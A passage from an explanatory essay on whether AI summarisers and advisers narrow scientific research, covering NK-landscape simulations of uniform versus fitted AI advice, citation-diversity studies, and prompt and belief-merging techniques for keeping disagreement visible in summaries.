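Here $d$ is the strategy, $d_i$ is one choice in it, $\phi_i$ is that choice's contribution, and $S_i$ is the $K$ other choices that affect that contribution. The modeller draws $\phi_i$ at random for each combination of $d_i$ and $S_i$.

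Suppose a superconductor laboratory has to choose a sample (a thin film or a large crystal), a probe (light or neutrons) and a method of analysis (standard or machine learning). If each choice affects the other two, $N$ is 3 and $K$ is 2. The table gives invented scores for the eight strategies.

| Sample and probe | Standard analysis | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Film, light | 0.7 | 0.2 |
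| Film, neutrons | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Crystal, light | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Crystal, neutrons | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The 0.9 might be the average of contributions of 1.0 from the sample, 0.9 from the probe and 0.8 from the analysis. If the laboratory went back to standard analysis, all three contributions could change, and in this example their average falls to 0.6.

A laboratory explores by changing one choice at a time and keeping the change if its score rises. A laboratory that uses a film, light and standard analysis scores 0.7, and any single change lowers that score, so its strategy is a local peak. The best strategy differs in all three choices, so the laboratory will never reach it this way. If the choices did not interact ($K = 0$), there would be only one peak and every laboratory would reach it. With 20 choices there are more than a million strategies, and when $K$ is large many of them are local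 peaks.

Huang, in *Landscapes and Bandits*, treats this model and the bandit model as two versions of one problem. The bandit model has only two options, but their results are noisy. The landscape model has far too many options to try, but trying a strategy once reveals its exact score. In both, people do whatever looks best at the moment, and a community can stop searching too early.

### Copying the best and copying the better

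In 2007, Lazer and Friedman simulated groups who searched an NK landscape by copying their best-scoring contact and changing one choice at a time. Groups in which everyone saw every strategy improved quickly and then stalled, because they had all copied the same early leader and climbed the same local peak. Groups whose members saw only their near neighbours improved more slowly but finished higher. Zollman's rings and complete networks show the same trade-off, but there a run of unlucky results leads the group to settle too early. In Lazer and Friedman's model, well-connected groups settle too early even though every score is accurate.

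This result depends on people mainly copying. In a model by Akçakır and colleagues, people can also collaborate on new solutions, and well-connected groups do better when people mostly collaborate. A well-connected group can also get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

*Better than Best* (Wu 2023) compared two communities of 100 scientists that differed only in whom their members copied. Both had the same landscape of 20 choices, the same contacts and the same starting strategies. Every few rounds, scientists in the first community copied their highest-scoring contact, while those in the second copied a random contact who had scored higher than they had. In the other rounds, everyone tried changing a single choice. The first community was ahead early on and reached agreement sooner, but the second usually finished with the higher score. It did so in more than 74%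 of all combinations of settings, and in every combination where scientists copied less often than every round. Denser networks greatly lowered the first community's final score but hardly affected the second's.

The three-choice example shows why. Suppose laboratory X uses a film, light and standard analysis (0.7), Y uses a crystal, neutrons and standard analysis (0.6), and Z uses a crystal, light and standard analysis (0.4). They copy every third round, starting now. If all copy the best, Y and Z adopt X's strategy and nobody ever gets past 0.7. If each instead copies a randomly chosen laboratory that is doing better, Y still adopts X's strategy, because only X is ahead of it, but Z has an even chance of adopting Y's. If it does, Z has two rounds to explore before it copies again, and in each round it has a one in three chance of trying machine learning and reaching 0.9. Z therefore finds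 the best strategy about 28% of the time, and the others can then copy it.

Copying anyone with a better strategy never lowers a scientist's score, so this rule is easier to accept than testing a method she thinks is worse. But it asks her to pass up the best strategy she can see, and others can take advantage of that. When 40% of a community copied anyone better and the rest copied the best, those who copied the best scored higher early on and then benefited from the others' discoveries. The mixed community finished above one where everyone copied the best and below one where everyone copied anyone better.

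### An adviser that recommends the leader's method

Fazelpour and colleagues added an AI adviser to a landscape of this kind. Their communities have 100 scientists, and each research strategy has 20 choices, ten of which are open to AI advice. In their example of drug development, an AI tool could advise on which model to use to predict a molecule's properties, but not on how to involve patients' communities in a trial. Each scientist has the expertise to explore 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 choices on her own, depending on the setting.

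In each round, a scientist does one of three things.

1. With a probability of 10% or 20%, she looks at her contacts and copies the whole strategy of the most successful one, if it scores higher than hers.
2. Otherwise she may ask the adviser. It gives her the ten AI-advisable choices of the highest-scoring scientist in the whole community, and she adopts them if they raise her score.
3. If she does neither, she changes one choice within her expertise and keeps the change if it helps.

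Fazelpour and colleagues varied how often scientists asked the adviser in rounds when they did not copy, from one-eighth to seven-eighths of those rounds. They ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of an otherwise identical community that had no AI.

They also varied how far the two halves of the problem could be solved separately, which they call modularity. When $K$ is 9, each contribution depends on ten choices, including its own. At a modularity of 0.8, eight of those ten are in the same half of the strategy and two are in the other. At 0.6 the split is six to four, and at 1 the halves are independent problems.

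They measured diversity by counting the choices on which two scientists differed, averaging over all pairs, and summing over the rounds. Nearly every community ended up with a single strategy, with or without an adviser, so the measure reflects how much variety there was before that and how long it lasted. Uniform advice reduced diversity in every setting, by 25% on average.

Losing diversity was not always harmful. At a modularity of 0.8 or more, communities that used the adviser at low or moderate rates finished with better strategies than communities without one, although their diversity fell the most. At 0.7 or less, diversity fell less, but the adviser made little or no difference to the final result, except that heavy use made it worse. Measuring how similar scientists' methods have become is therefore not enough to tell whether a community has found a good method or stopped searching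 too soon.

The adviser was also less useful to more capable communities. Over the first tenth of the rounds, it brought large gains to every community. Communities whose scientists could explore only five choices by themselves kept a small part of that gain to the end. When scientists could explore 15, the early gain often turned into a loss, because those communities would have searched most of the landscape without help. Someone who evaluated such a tool after a year or two might see only the early gain.

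### Why the same advice can hurt

Fazelpour and colleagues identify two causes. The first is early convergence, as in Lazer and Friedman's well-connected groups. The adviser recommends whatever the current leader does, which may be only a local peak.

Suppose that in the three-choice example a tool advises only on the analysis, and that the film-and-light laboratory with a score of 0.7 is in the lead. The tool recommends standard analysis to everyone. A laboratory that uses a crystal, light and machine learning takes the advice, and its score rises from 0.3 to 0.4. If it had explored alone, it would have had a 75% chance of ending up at 0.9, because switching to neutrons would have taken it straight there. After taking the advice, it has only a 50% chance of reaching 0.9.

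The second cause is advice that doesn't fit the laboratory that asked for it. Suppose one laboratory has now found the strategy that scores 0.9, so the tool recommends machine learning to everyone. That is excellent advice for a laboratory with a crystal and neutrons, but a laboratory with a film and light would see its score fall from 0.7 to 0.2 if it followed it. The film-and-light laboratory rejects the advice, but it has used a round asking when it could have been exploring. If many laboratories lose rounds this way, they make fewer discoveries themselves and have fewer good strategies to copy from one another.

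Early convergence causes most of the harm when the halves of the problem are separate or scientists ask often, because in both cases they adopt more of the advice. Poor fit matters most when the halves depend on each other.

### Varied advice and fitted advice

Fazelpour and colleagues tested a remedy for each cause. In the first remedy, the AI adviser picks one of the ten highest-scoring scientists at random each time and passes on that scientist's choices. In the second, it works out which single change among the ten choices it can advise on would help the asker most, given everything else she does. The table compares the final results with those of a community that has no AI.

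| Advice | Halves mostly separate | Halves entangled |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's choices | Better at low and moderate use | No better, and worse with heavy use |
| A random top scientist's choices | Better even with heavy use, if the halves are fully separate | No better, and worse with heavy use |
| The best single change for the asker | Better, but by less when the halves are fully separate | Much better |

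Random choice among good options works for much the same reason as Wu's rule: it keeps several strategies in use. It can't solve the problem of fit, because it only changes which unsuitable recommendation each scientist gets. Fitted advice addresses both causes by giving scientists in different positions different recommendations. At low rates of use, a community using fitted advice kept as much diversity as one without AI, or slightly more.

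Fitted advice did less well when the halves were fully separate, and Fazelpour and colleagues give two likely reasons. One is that the adviser considers only one change at a time. In the three-choice example, it too would recommend standard analysis to the laboratory with a crystal, light and machine learning, because that is the only helpful change within its scope. An adviser that could recommend two changes at once did better. The other reason is that scientists learn nothing about the other half from time spent on the half the adviser can help with. When scientists' own exploration was mostly in the half the adviser couldn't help with, the gains grew at every level of modularity.

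Besides fitting its advice to the asker, the fitted adviser differs from the uniform one by suggesting one change instead of ten and by not drawing on what other scientists do. To find out which difference mattered, Fazelpour and colleagues built another adviser that copies all ten choices from the one of the 99 other scientists whose choices would work best with the asker's remaining ten. This adviser also did much better than the uniform one, so fit accounts for a large part of the gain. They consider it unrealistic, because it would have to predict the results of 99 combinations that nobody has tried.

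### What the simulated adviser knows

Every adviser in the study has information that a literature summariser lacks. The uniform adviser has a record of who currently has the best strategy. A summariser has to rely on published papers, which appear late, describe methods incompletely and seldom report failures, so it can mistake the most cited method for the most successful one. The fitted adviser also has all 20 of the asker's choices and the true score of every change it considers. Fazelpour and colleagues tried a version that sometimes suggested a random change, and it did only slightly worse, but its other suggestions were still correct. A real tool would also need laboratories to write down habits that their members may never have put into words.

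A less knowledgeable adviser could do more harm or less. Huang finds that noise often helps a group search a landscape, because it makes people explore more. A tool that made different mistakes with different scientists might therefore leave a community more varied, as the random adviser did. If it made the same mistake with everyone, it would lose this benefit and give scientists a worse method to agree on.

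Unlike real scientists, the simulated ones also see at once whether a recommendation raises their score, so bad advice wastes one round and never leads them to a worse strategy. A real laboratory may need years to find out that a method doesn't suit its problem, and scientists tend to ask for advice on the parts of their work they are least able to judge. Fazelpour and colleagues expect unsuitable advice to do much more harm in practice than in the model. The model can't show whether fitted advice would reinforce what a scientist already thinks, because the simulated scientists have no beliefs that could be wrong.

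Some omissions, by contrast, probably make the model's scientists converge more readily than real ones would. Nobody in the model gains from being first or from working where few others do. Kitcher's ambitious chemists would leave a crowded method, but crowding does not affect the choices of the scientists in this model.

### Summaries and recommendations

The uniform adviser causes harm by giving every scientist the same recommendation, not by favouring the majority. At the start of a run, it may recommend a combination of choices that only one scientist in a hundred uses. A summariser that gave every view its proper share could therefore cause the same harm if it ended with a sentence on which method works best.

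A summary could instead report the most common method, which did better in one model. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups working on problems made up of 15 choices. In some groups, each member considered the best strategy among three randomly chosen contacts, while in others each member considered the most common one. Members adopted that strategy only if it scored higher than their own, and otherwise tried changing one of their own choices. On complex problems, the groups that copied the best strategy were ahead at first, but those that copied the most common one finished well above them.

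The effect of the network also depended on the type of copying. Groups that copied the best strategy did better with sparse contacts, as Lazer and Friedman had found, while groups that copied the most common strategy did better with dense contacts. This may explain why Mason and Watts's volunteers earned more in well-connected groups, since they were especially likely to copy a solution that two or three others already had. Pykälä, Dillion and Galesic (2026), in *Heterogeneous learning strategies interact with social network structure and problem complexity*, find that successful groups can mix the two kinds of copying, and that no single mixture is best for every network and problem.

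These results are only partly reassuring about summaries that favour the majority. Copying the most common strategy worked partly because each person saw only three others, so often no strategy was more common than the rest and people went back to exploring. When they looked at nine others, they did worse. A summariser that reported the most common method in a whole literature would give everyone the same answer from a very large sample, which would probably remove most of the benefit. The simulated groups also never adopted a popular strategy without first checking whether it was better for them.

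Checking whether an idea suits one's own problem seems to matter more than where the idea comes from. In *From Individual to Social Imitation*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) modelled 100 firms that could draw on a shared catalogue, rebuilt every round from combinations of choices that recurred among the ten best performers. This catalogue resembles a good summary more than a single recommendation does, because it lists many partial methods. Firms that took an entry without checking whether it suited them did no better than firms that copied part of a successful neighbour's strategy. Firms that compared five entries against their own set-up and took the best did better than every alternative on 51 of 69 landscapes. Most of the gain came from comparing the first eight or so options, and almost none remained when a firm's judgement of fit was unrelated to the real result. Firms that couldn't judge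 fit didn't benefit when other firms could.

In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), the same two researchers measured how each way of learning affected the diversity of firms. Copying the best neighbour reduced diversity more than twice as much as choosing from the catalogue with local judgement (0.140 against 0.060 on their measure). The two arrangements differ in several respects, so the catalogue alone may not explain the gap. Making every firm adopt the most widely supported practice lowered performance.

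Scientists aren't firms, and the firms in these simulations could usually foresee exactly how a practice would turn out. But the simulations do suggest that a useful summary has to include the conditions under which a method worked, because a physicist can't judge whether the method suits her laboratory without them. Language models often omit those conditions, which makes a list of methods read more like a recommendation for everybody.

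A summary also needs to draw on failures. Almirall and Tucci found that the ten best firms performed too similarly to reveal which of their shared practices had helped. Identifying which practices help requires comparing firms that use them with firms that don't, including unsuccessful ones. A summariser has the same problem when the literature contains few null results, however many papers it can access.

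A practice can also stay popular after it stops being useful. Almirall and Tucci redrew every score halfway through a run to simulate a complete change in the environment. Fewer than one in twelve of the practices in the catalogue lost their support, even though the options it offered now varied much less in value. The catalogue recorded what leading firms were doing, and those firms had not yet had time to change.

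## Whether science has narrowed as scientists adopted AI

In Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations, giving every scientist the same advice made communities less diverse. Something similar could happen in real science if the third premise is true and many scientists act on summaries from the same few systems. Their research should then cover fewer rival ideas than it otherwise would. Large datasets exist on both points, but most concern AI in general, which scientists use for many things besides reading.

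### How much scientists use AI for reading

Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, of the 637 scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed in the United States and Britain, 46.6% used AI tools intensively, 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes and 7.2% rarely or never. The team recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users. The figures also cover far more than summaries. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists used specialised models, such as those that predict protein shapes, about as much as coding assistants. They say scientists use language models mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts.

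OpenAI's study of 1,819 academics separates these tasks more clearly. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication 27%, according to 智东西. The 28% is probably an upper limit on the share of messages that asked for summaries, because it also includes requests such as explaining a formula. It leaves out summaries that scientists get elsewhere, such as the ones Google shows above its search results. 许 adds that software sorted the messages and nobody read them, which protected the scientists' privacy but prevented anyone from checking the sorting by hand.

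Liao and colleagues also found that scientists often asked ChatGPT for research ideas while exploring directions, but usually supplied the idea themselves when developing a specific question. A lopsided answer would therefore have the most influence at the start, when the physicist with one student to assign is still choosing between magnetism and vibrations.

Scientists do check AI output. Codreanu told Hall that among those in the Codreanu survey who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. In OpenAI's survey of 251 participants, the most common complaint, made by 45.4%, was the time needed to check and correct answers. But this checking mostly catches false statements. The physicist could confirm every sentence in her report on superconductors and still not notice that it had left out a rival explanation.

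Scientists are also fairly sceptical of the tools. Issues in Science and Technology reports that only 22% of American researchers in a 2025 survey thought AI would improve the quality of their work. But only 27% of researchers worldwide thought they had enough training to use it, so many may not know which faults to look for.

Company records can't show whether using AI changes what scientists work on. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions with Claude, but a session ends before the scientist decides what to do next. Liao told reporters that how many ideas from AI end up in finished papers, and what wider effect they have, is still an important open question. It is well established that many scientists read with the help of a few products, but not that they choose their projects based on that reading.

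### A map of 41 million papers

The best-known evidence that AI has narrowed science comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They trained a small language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, and applied it to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It classed 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as AI-assisted. Twelve experts labelled a sample of the papers without seeing the model's answers, and the model had an $F_1$ score of 0.875 out of 1 against their labels.

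To measure how much ground a set of papers covers, the team used a second model that converts each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. The list works like a position on a map, with papers on similar subjects close together. If $p_i$ is the position of paper $i$ and $c$ is the average position of all $n$ papers in the set, the "knowledge extent" of the set is

$$\mathrm{KE} = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \lVert p_i - c \rVert,$$

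the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. Because there are far more papers without AI than with it, the team drew 1,000 papers of each kind at random, compared their extents, and repeated this 1,000 times in each discipline. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

This measure depends heavily on unusual papers. If 999 papers in a set are about proteins and one is about asteroids, the asteroid paper alone determines the extent. The team therefore also calculated the entropy of each set, which is the basis of the Hill-Shannon diversity that Wright and colleagues used for claims. The AI papers had lower entropy in every discipline, so they were also more concentrated on particular problems.

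Another problem is that the comparison sets papers that share a method against papers that use every other method. Abstracts that mention neural networks resemble one another partly because of that shared subject. A thousand papers that all used X-ray crystallography would probably also cover less ground than a thousand drawn from the rest of science. A fairer test would check whether AI papers are closer together than papers that share some other popular technique. However, the classifier presumably let some non-AI papers into the AI group, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

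Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a smaller range of topics than other papers from the same disciplines. They describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but the finding doesn't establish that. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 varied papers a year, and a few of its members then publish ten extra papers on reading heart scans by computer. The ten are less varied than the thousand, but the field still covers all the topics it did before. It narrows only if those scientists would otherwise have worked on a wider range of subjects.

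That may well happen, because the rewards for using AI are large. Scientists who used it published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.7 for the others. If scientists can still expect more citations from a crowded topic, ambition will not spread them out as it did Kitcher's chemists.

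### Why AI papers cluster

Hao and colleagues found that the amount of available data seemed to matter a good deal to whether scientists used AI on a topic. The topic's popularity, the impact of earlier work on it and its priority for funders were almost unrelated to the use of AI. Machine learning programs need many examples to learn from, so scientists use them where somebody has already collected the data. Hao and colleagues worry that questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are often scarce, will get less attention.

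They also measured how much the scientists who follow up an AI paper respond to one another. If $n$ later papers cite the same original, they can form at most $n(n-1)/2$ citations among themselves, and the team defined engagement as the share of these that exist. Papers that followed AI work had 22% less engagement than papers that followed other work. Among ten later papers, which can form at most 45 such citations, that is roughly the difference between nine citations (20% engagement) and seven (about 16%).

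Less engagement is a loss by Longino's standard, though in Zollman's model it might protect rival methods. But that protection matters only if scientists are testing different methods, and Hao and colleagues found signs that some may be doing nearly the same research without knowing it. They compared 590 million pairs of papers that cited the same earlier paper. In about 9% of the pairs, one paper cited the other. Pairs without such a citation were usually farther apart on the map, but the closest of these pairs were much closer together than the closest pairs in which one paper cited the other.

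The narrowing appears only across many papers, since an individual AI paper leads to slightly more varied work than an ordinary one. The team measured the range of work covered by a single paper together with all the later papers that cite it, which was 3.46% larger for AI papers. Citations were also distributed more unequally among AI papers, with about 22% of them receiving 80% of the citations.

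### What the map can say about summaries

Most of this evidence predates modern summarisers. Hao and colleagues divide the period into a machine learning era up to 2014, a deep learning era from 2015 to 2022 and a generative AI era from 2023. The most common methods across the whole period include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and convolutional neural networks, which are good at recognising images. Language models are also among the most common. The results for the generative AI era agree with the earlier ones, but the team calls its analysis of that era "necessarily more preliminary". A paper on a new topic can take years to plan, fund and publish, so few projects that began with a ChatGPT summary can have appeared by March 2025, when the data end.

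Using AI as a research method also differs from reading AI summaries. A biologist who trains a program to count cells in photographs needs a large collection of photographs, so she is drawn to subjects that have one. Someone who asks a chatbot what binds the electrons in superconductors needs no data of their own. A summariser might still favour subjects with many papers, because it has more to draw on, but this would be a separate cause of narrowing, which Hao and colleagues did not test.

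The study's classification of papers can also miss AI's influence. A physicist who chooses her topic from a deep research report and then does an ordinary experiment has no reason to mention AI in her abstract, so the study would count her paper as one without AI. If summaries are narrowing what scientists do, much of the effect would therefore fall in the comparison group and shrink the gap between the groups.

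Knowledge extent would also miss much of the false convergence that people worry about, because the map records which questions scientists ask and false convergence usually concerns rival answers to the same question. Two papers on copper-based superconductors, one explaining the superconductivity by magnetic fluctuations and the other by crystal vibrations, would probably be close together on the map because they share a subject and most of their vocabulary. If every laboratory gave up on the vibration explanation, the extent of the field might hardly change.

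### The range of work that language model users cite

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied language models directly in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (*Science*) and found, in contrast, that scientists who used them to write cited a wider range of earlier work. They looked for signs of machine-written text in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. After scientists started using language models to write, they posted between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. They also cited more books and more documents that were recent and had few citations.

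The team also used data on 246 million visits to scientific documents to study how AI search affects reading. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, while Google's remained conventional for some time, so the team compared the documents that readers reached from each. Readers who came from Bing reached newer documents and more books. This evidence is closer to the worry than Hao and colleagues' because it concerns how scientists find what they read.

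The finding that language model users cite newer and less-cited documents counts against a simple version of the worry, in which language models send everyone to the same famous papers. But the team identified language model users by their writing, and someone who uses ChatGPT to polish an abstract may do all her reading without it. The preference for recent documents also explains part of the preference for those with few citations, since new papers have had little time to collect any. The finding is also about reference lists rather than summaries, and a scientist can cite an obscure paper in one clause and still plan her experiments around the majority view.

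Each scientist can read more widely while the field as a whole reads more narrowly. Suppose 30 physicists each cite ten papers, most of which they learned about from their own colleagues, and together they cite 150 different papers. They then start using the same tool, and each cites 20 papers, all drawn from the same 40. Each physicist now cites twice as many papers as before, but the field as a whole cites only about a quarter as many different papers. Ruling this out would require counting the different papers that a whole field cites.

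### References suggested by a model

Studies that have a model choose citations without a scientist find a stronger preference for famous work. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024) took 166 papers from leading AI conferences, all published after GPT-4's training cutoff, with 3,066 references in total. They removed the details of each citation from the text and asked GPT-4 to suggest the missing paper. Its suggestions resembled the authors' choices in many ways but favoured highly cited papers more strongly. The difference remained after controlling for the papers' age, venue, number of authors and title length.

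Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) extended the test beyond computer science in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* GPT-4o suggested 274,951 references for 10,000 papers from many fields. Some of the suggested papers did not exist, and the number varied by field. The ones that existed were again more cited than the papers' own references, and also more recent. The suggestions were about as relevant to each paper's content as the paper's own references.

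These results may not conflict with those of Kusumegi and colleagues, because the models in Algaba's tests relied only on their training, which makes them likely to suggest papers that many others in the training text mention. Bing's chatbot searched the web, which can turn up a paper nobody has cited yet. Search results similarly widened the range of claims in Wright and colleagues' tests. Scientists also choose among the suggestions and add papers they already know. The bias towards famous papers should therefore matter most to someone who asks a chatbot without web search about a subject new to her.

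A bias towards highly cited papers also need not favour the majority view. A famous paper may defend a minority position, and a field's most cited paper can be one that people cite mainly to disagree with it. The bias favours the majority when the minority view has few well-known papers, as the bacterial theory of ulcers did in 1953.

### The dispute over online journals

A similar fear arose earlier, when journals moved online in the 1990s and 2000s and scientists who used to leaf through printed issues began to search for articles instead. The sociologist James Evans, who later worked with Hao on the study of 41 million papers, examined the effect in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008). He used a database of 34 million articles and information on when each journal became available online. As more issues of a journal went online, scientists tended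 to cite newer articles, to cite fewer different articles and journals, and to concentrate their citations more on those.

Evans suggested that people browsing printed journals come across articles they were not searching for, whereas search engines and links take them quickly to the prevailing opinion. This could help scientists agree sooner but also reduce the range of findings they build on. The worry about language model summaries is almost the same.

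Within a year, Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault challenged him in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (2009). They measured how concentrated citations were in each year's papers, in the natural sciences and engineering, medicine, the social sciences and the humanities. Their measures included the share of papers cited at least once and the share needed to account for 20%, 50% and 80% of all citations. By every measure, citations were becoming more widely spread.

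Both findings could be true. Evans asked how citations changed as particular journals went online, while Larivière and colleagues measured the total trend, whatever its causes. Suppose longer reference lists raised the share of papers cited at least once by ten percentage points, and online access lowered it by three. Larivière and colleagues would find a rise of seven points, and Evans would be right that online access had narrowed citation. Evans's approach is better for estimating what a technology does, but the total matters more for deciding how worried to be, because a small narrowing effect does little harm when citation is widening overall.

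Scientists who use AI summarisers could work on fewer topics even while the range of topics across science grows. If that range shrank, summarisers might not be the cause, since a cut in funding could have the same effect.

### Separating cause from selection

A comparison made at one moment cannot show whether AI has narrowed scientists' work, because those who chose to use it may already have differed from the rest. Suppose someone scores each scientist's range of topics from 0 to 10 and finds that users of a summariser average 6 and other scientists 8. Assuming the other scientists have not changed, the tool has probably narrowed its users' work if they averaged 8 before they had it, made no difference if they averaged 6, and widened their work if they averaged 5.

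Hao and colleagues partly addressed this in their career results by comparing scientists with similar early records. They accept that they cannot fully establish that AI caused the changes they found. The causal direction is especially doubtful for topics. Scientists who already work with large datasets have more reason to adopt machine learning, so the data could explain both their topics and their use of AI.

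Following the same scientists before and after they adopt a tool controls for differences between them that do not change over time, but not for changes in their plans that lead them to adopt it. A physicist might start using a summariser because she had already decided to move into a crowded field and needed to catch up. Her topics would narrow after she began using it, but the tool would not be the reason.

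The effect of an AI tool is easier to measure when something other than scientists' own plans decides who gets it. The launch of Bing's chatbot was useful because Microsoft chose the date. OpenAI's programme for academics may offer another opportunity. According to 智东西, the company planned to open a new round of applications on 23 November 2026 and give free subscriptions to the first 50,000 eligible applicants and two collaborators each. If the places ran out, the last people to get one and the first to miss out would probably be very similar, and a researcher could compare what the two groups published over the next few years. Many who missed out would use a free version or a competitor's tool, so the comparison would understate the difference between having a tool and having none. Allocating the places by lottery would make the comparison cleaner and cost OpenAI nothing extra.

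Even a lottery could miss a narrowing of science if researchers looked at scientists one at a time. Suppose a summariser encourages each physicist to try something new, but suggests the same new thing to all of them. Each physicist's range of topics would grow while the group's shrank, so researchers would have to compare the range of work across each group as a whole. Scientists who use the tool also influence colleagues who don't, by reviewing their papers and hiring their students, which would blur the difference between the groups. Giving the tool to some whole fields or universities before others would reduce that problem, but leave far fewer units to compare. If, say, 20 universities got the tool early and 20 got it late, the two groups might differ for reasons unrelated to the tool.

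## Ways to write summaries that keep disagreement visible

Nobody knows yet how much summaries have narrowed research, but developers can already change how summarisers handle disagreement. The simplest changes only add an instruction to the prompt. Others move the weighing of sources out of the language model or replace the summary paragraph with another format.

### Asking the model to hedge and attribute

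*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes a prompt for summarizing news articles that instructs the model to give both versions of a disputed fact, with their sources, instead of adopting the most repeated one. The model must also report a shared fact only once, however many articles contain it. This stops repetition from inflating the majority view, but readers no longer learn how many sources support each side.

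Instructions like these hardly changed how often models made disputed claims in tests by Liu and colleagues. The team had more success when models revised their answers. A model first used ten web pages to answer each question from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. Software then compared the claims in the answer with each page and showed the model any conflicts, and the model answered again. This raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, while a prompt that merely encouraged it to consider the evidence raised it to 86.8%. Where the software found conflicts, Gemini corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. The other three models gained between 1 and 2.5 percentage points.

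These questions have right answers, so the test doesn't show whether a second attempt would make a summary of an open dispute fairer. Checking also takes a lot of computation, because the software has to compare every claim with every source, which means 800 comparisons for a report with 40 claims and 20 sources. The software also treats all sources as equally reliable. When the team had one model rate the pages' trustworthiness first, its accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

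Yang and colleagues tried to reduce models' preference for whichever text comes first by adjusting the models' internal activations during writing. They recorded the activations for each text alone and for all the texts together, then added a correction based on the difference between the average of the separate activations and the joint ones. On sets of differing viewpoints, this lowered the score for uneven use of the texts from 36.9 to 27.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 34.5 to 32.0 for GPT-OSS-20B. The method requires access to a model's activations, so OpenAI could apply it to ChatGPT but scientists can't.

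A summary that uses every text equally gives each view space in proportion to the number of texts that support it. If 13 of 20 papers favour magnetic fluctuations, that view gets 65% of the summary. If the tool instead picked one paper for each view, every view would get the same amount of space.

### Combining positions before the model writes

A system by Aghaebe and colleagues, which they tested on film reviews, separates weighing the sources from writing the summary.

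1. A language model reads each review and records the critic's opinion of seven aspects of the film, such as the plot and the pacing.
2. Ordinary software combines these records into one set of verdicts by a fixed rule.
3. A language model turns the verdicts into sentences, and then into a paragraph, without seeing the reviews.

The rule in the second step comes from belief merging, a branch of logic that deals with combining inconsistent beliefs. The software considers all 128 possible sets of favourable or unfavourable verdicts on the seven aspects. It picks the set $w$ that disagrees least with the critics in total:

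$$D(w) = \sum_{c}\sum_{j=1}^{7} |w_j - c_j|.$$

Here $w_j$ is 1 if the verdict on aspect $j$ is favourable and 0 otherwise, and $c_j$ is critic $c$'s opinion of that aspect on a scale from 0 to 1.

The team summarised the reviews of 914 films, averaging 94 reviews each, and had GPT-4.1 score the summaries out of 10. Llama 3.1 8B's score for expressing disagreement clearly rose from 3.25 when it worked directly from the reviews to 6.79 when it worked from the merged verdicts. Much of this gain came from preventing failures, since the small Llama models sometimes produced computer code instead of a summary. Stronger models gained little or did worse. GPT-5 scored 6.66 when it combined the reviews itself, but 5.35 when it applied a similar prompt to the merged verdicts. The experiments took about 13 days on one graphics processor, plus about $600 for OpenAI's models.

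The rule itself is unsuitable for a scientific dispute. Each aspect contributes separately to $D$, so the software can choose the best verdict on each one independently. If every critic either likes or dislikes the plot, the best verdict is the more common one. When 60 critics praise the plot and 34 criticise it, the merged verdict is that the plot is good, exactly as if all 94 had praised it. The summaries can still contrast aspects, for example by praising the acting and criticising the plot, but the model that writes them gets no information about the critics' disagreement over the plot.

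Combining positions separately from writing the summary is still useful, because developers can replace the rule for combining them. A scientific tool could extract each paper's position, combine the positions in a way that keeps every view's share, and only then have a model write the summary. Readers could also look up the rule and object to it, which they can't do when a model weighs the papers as it writes.

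### A summary rewritten

Suppose 20 papers ask why frogs are disappearing from mountain ponds.

| Explanation the paper favours | Papers | Surveys | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming water | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| A fungus | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| No conclusion | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A majority-favouring summary might read:

> Mountain frogs are declining because their ponds are getting warmer. Frogs lay fewer eggs in warm water, and fewer of their tadpoles survive. Most researchers accept this explanation, and surveys in several mountain ranges support it. A few studies also mention a fungus.

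The fungus gets 7 of the 42 words, or 17%, although 29% of the papers that take a side favour it. By the earlier formula, this is a tilt of about $g = 1.8$. The summary also doesn't indicate that three of the four experiments support the fungus.

To rewrite a summary, the tool first records which explanation each paper favours, which explanations it tested, its method and its main finding. The record has to allow for papers that reach no conclusion. According to *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), systems that can only label evidence as supporting or refuting a claim risk misclassifying inconclusive or conflicting evidence.

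The tool also needs a rule for papers that don't mention an explanation. Suppose each paper discusses only the explanation it favours. The film software ignores any aspect that a critic doesn't mention, so it would find no opposition to either explanation and report that warming and the fungus are both to blame. If it treated silence as rejection instead, most papers would count against the fungus and the summary would leave it out.

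The rule in this example instead counts the papers and experiments in favour of each explanation, counts the papers that reach no conclusion, and notes whether any paper tested both explanations. The model receives these counts and the main findings, and writes:

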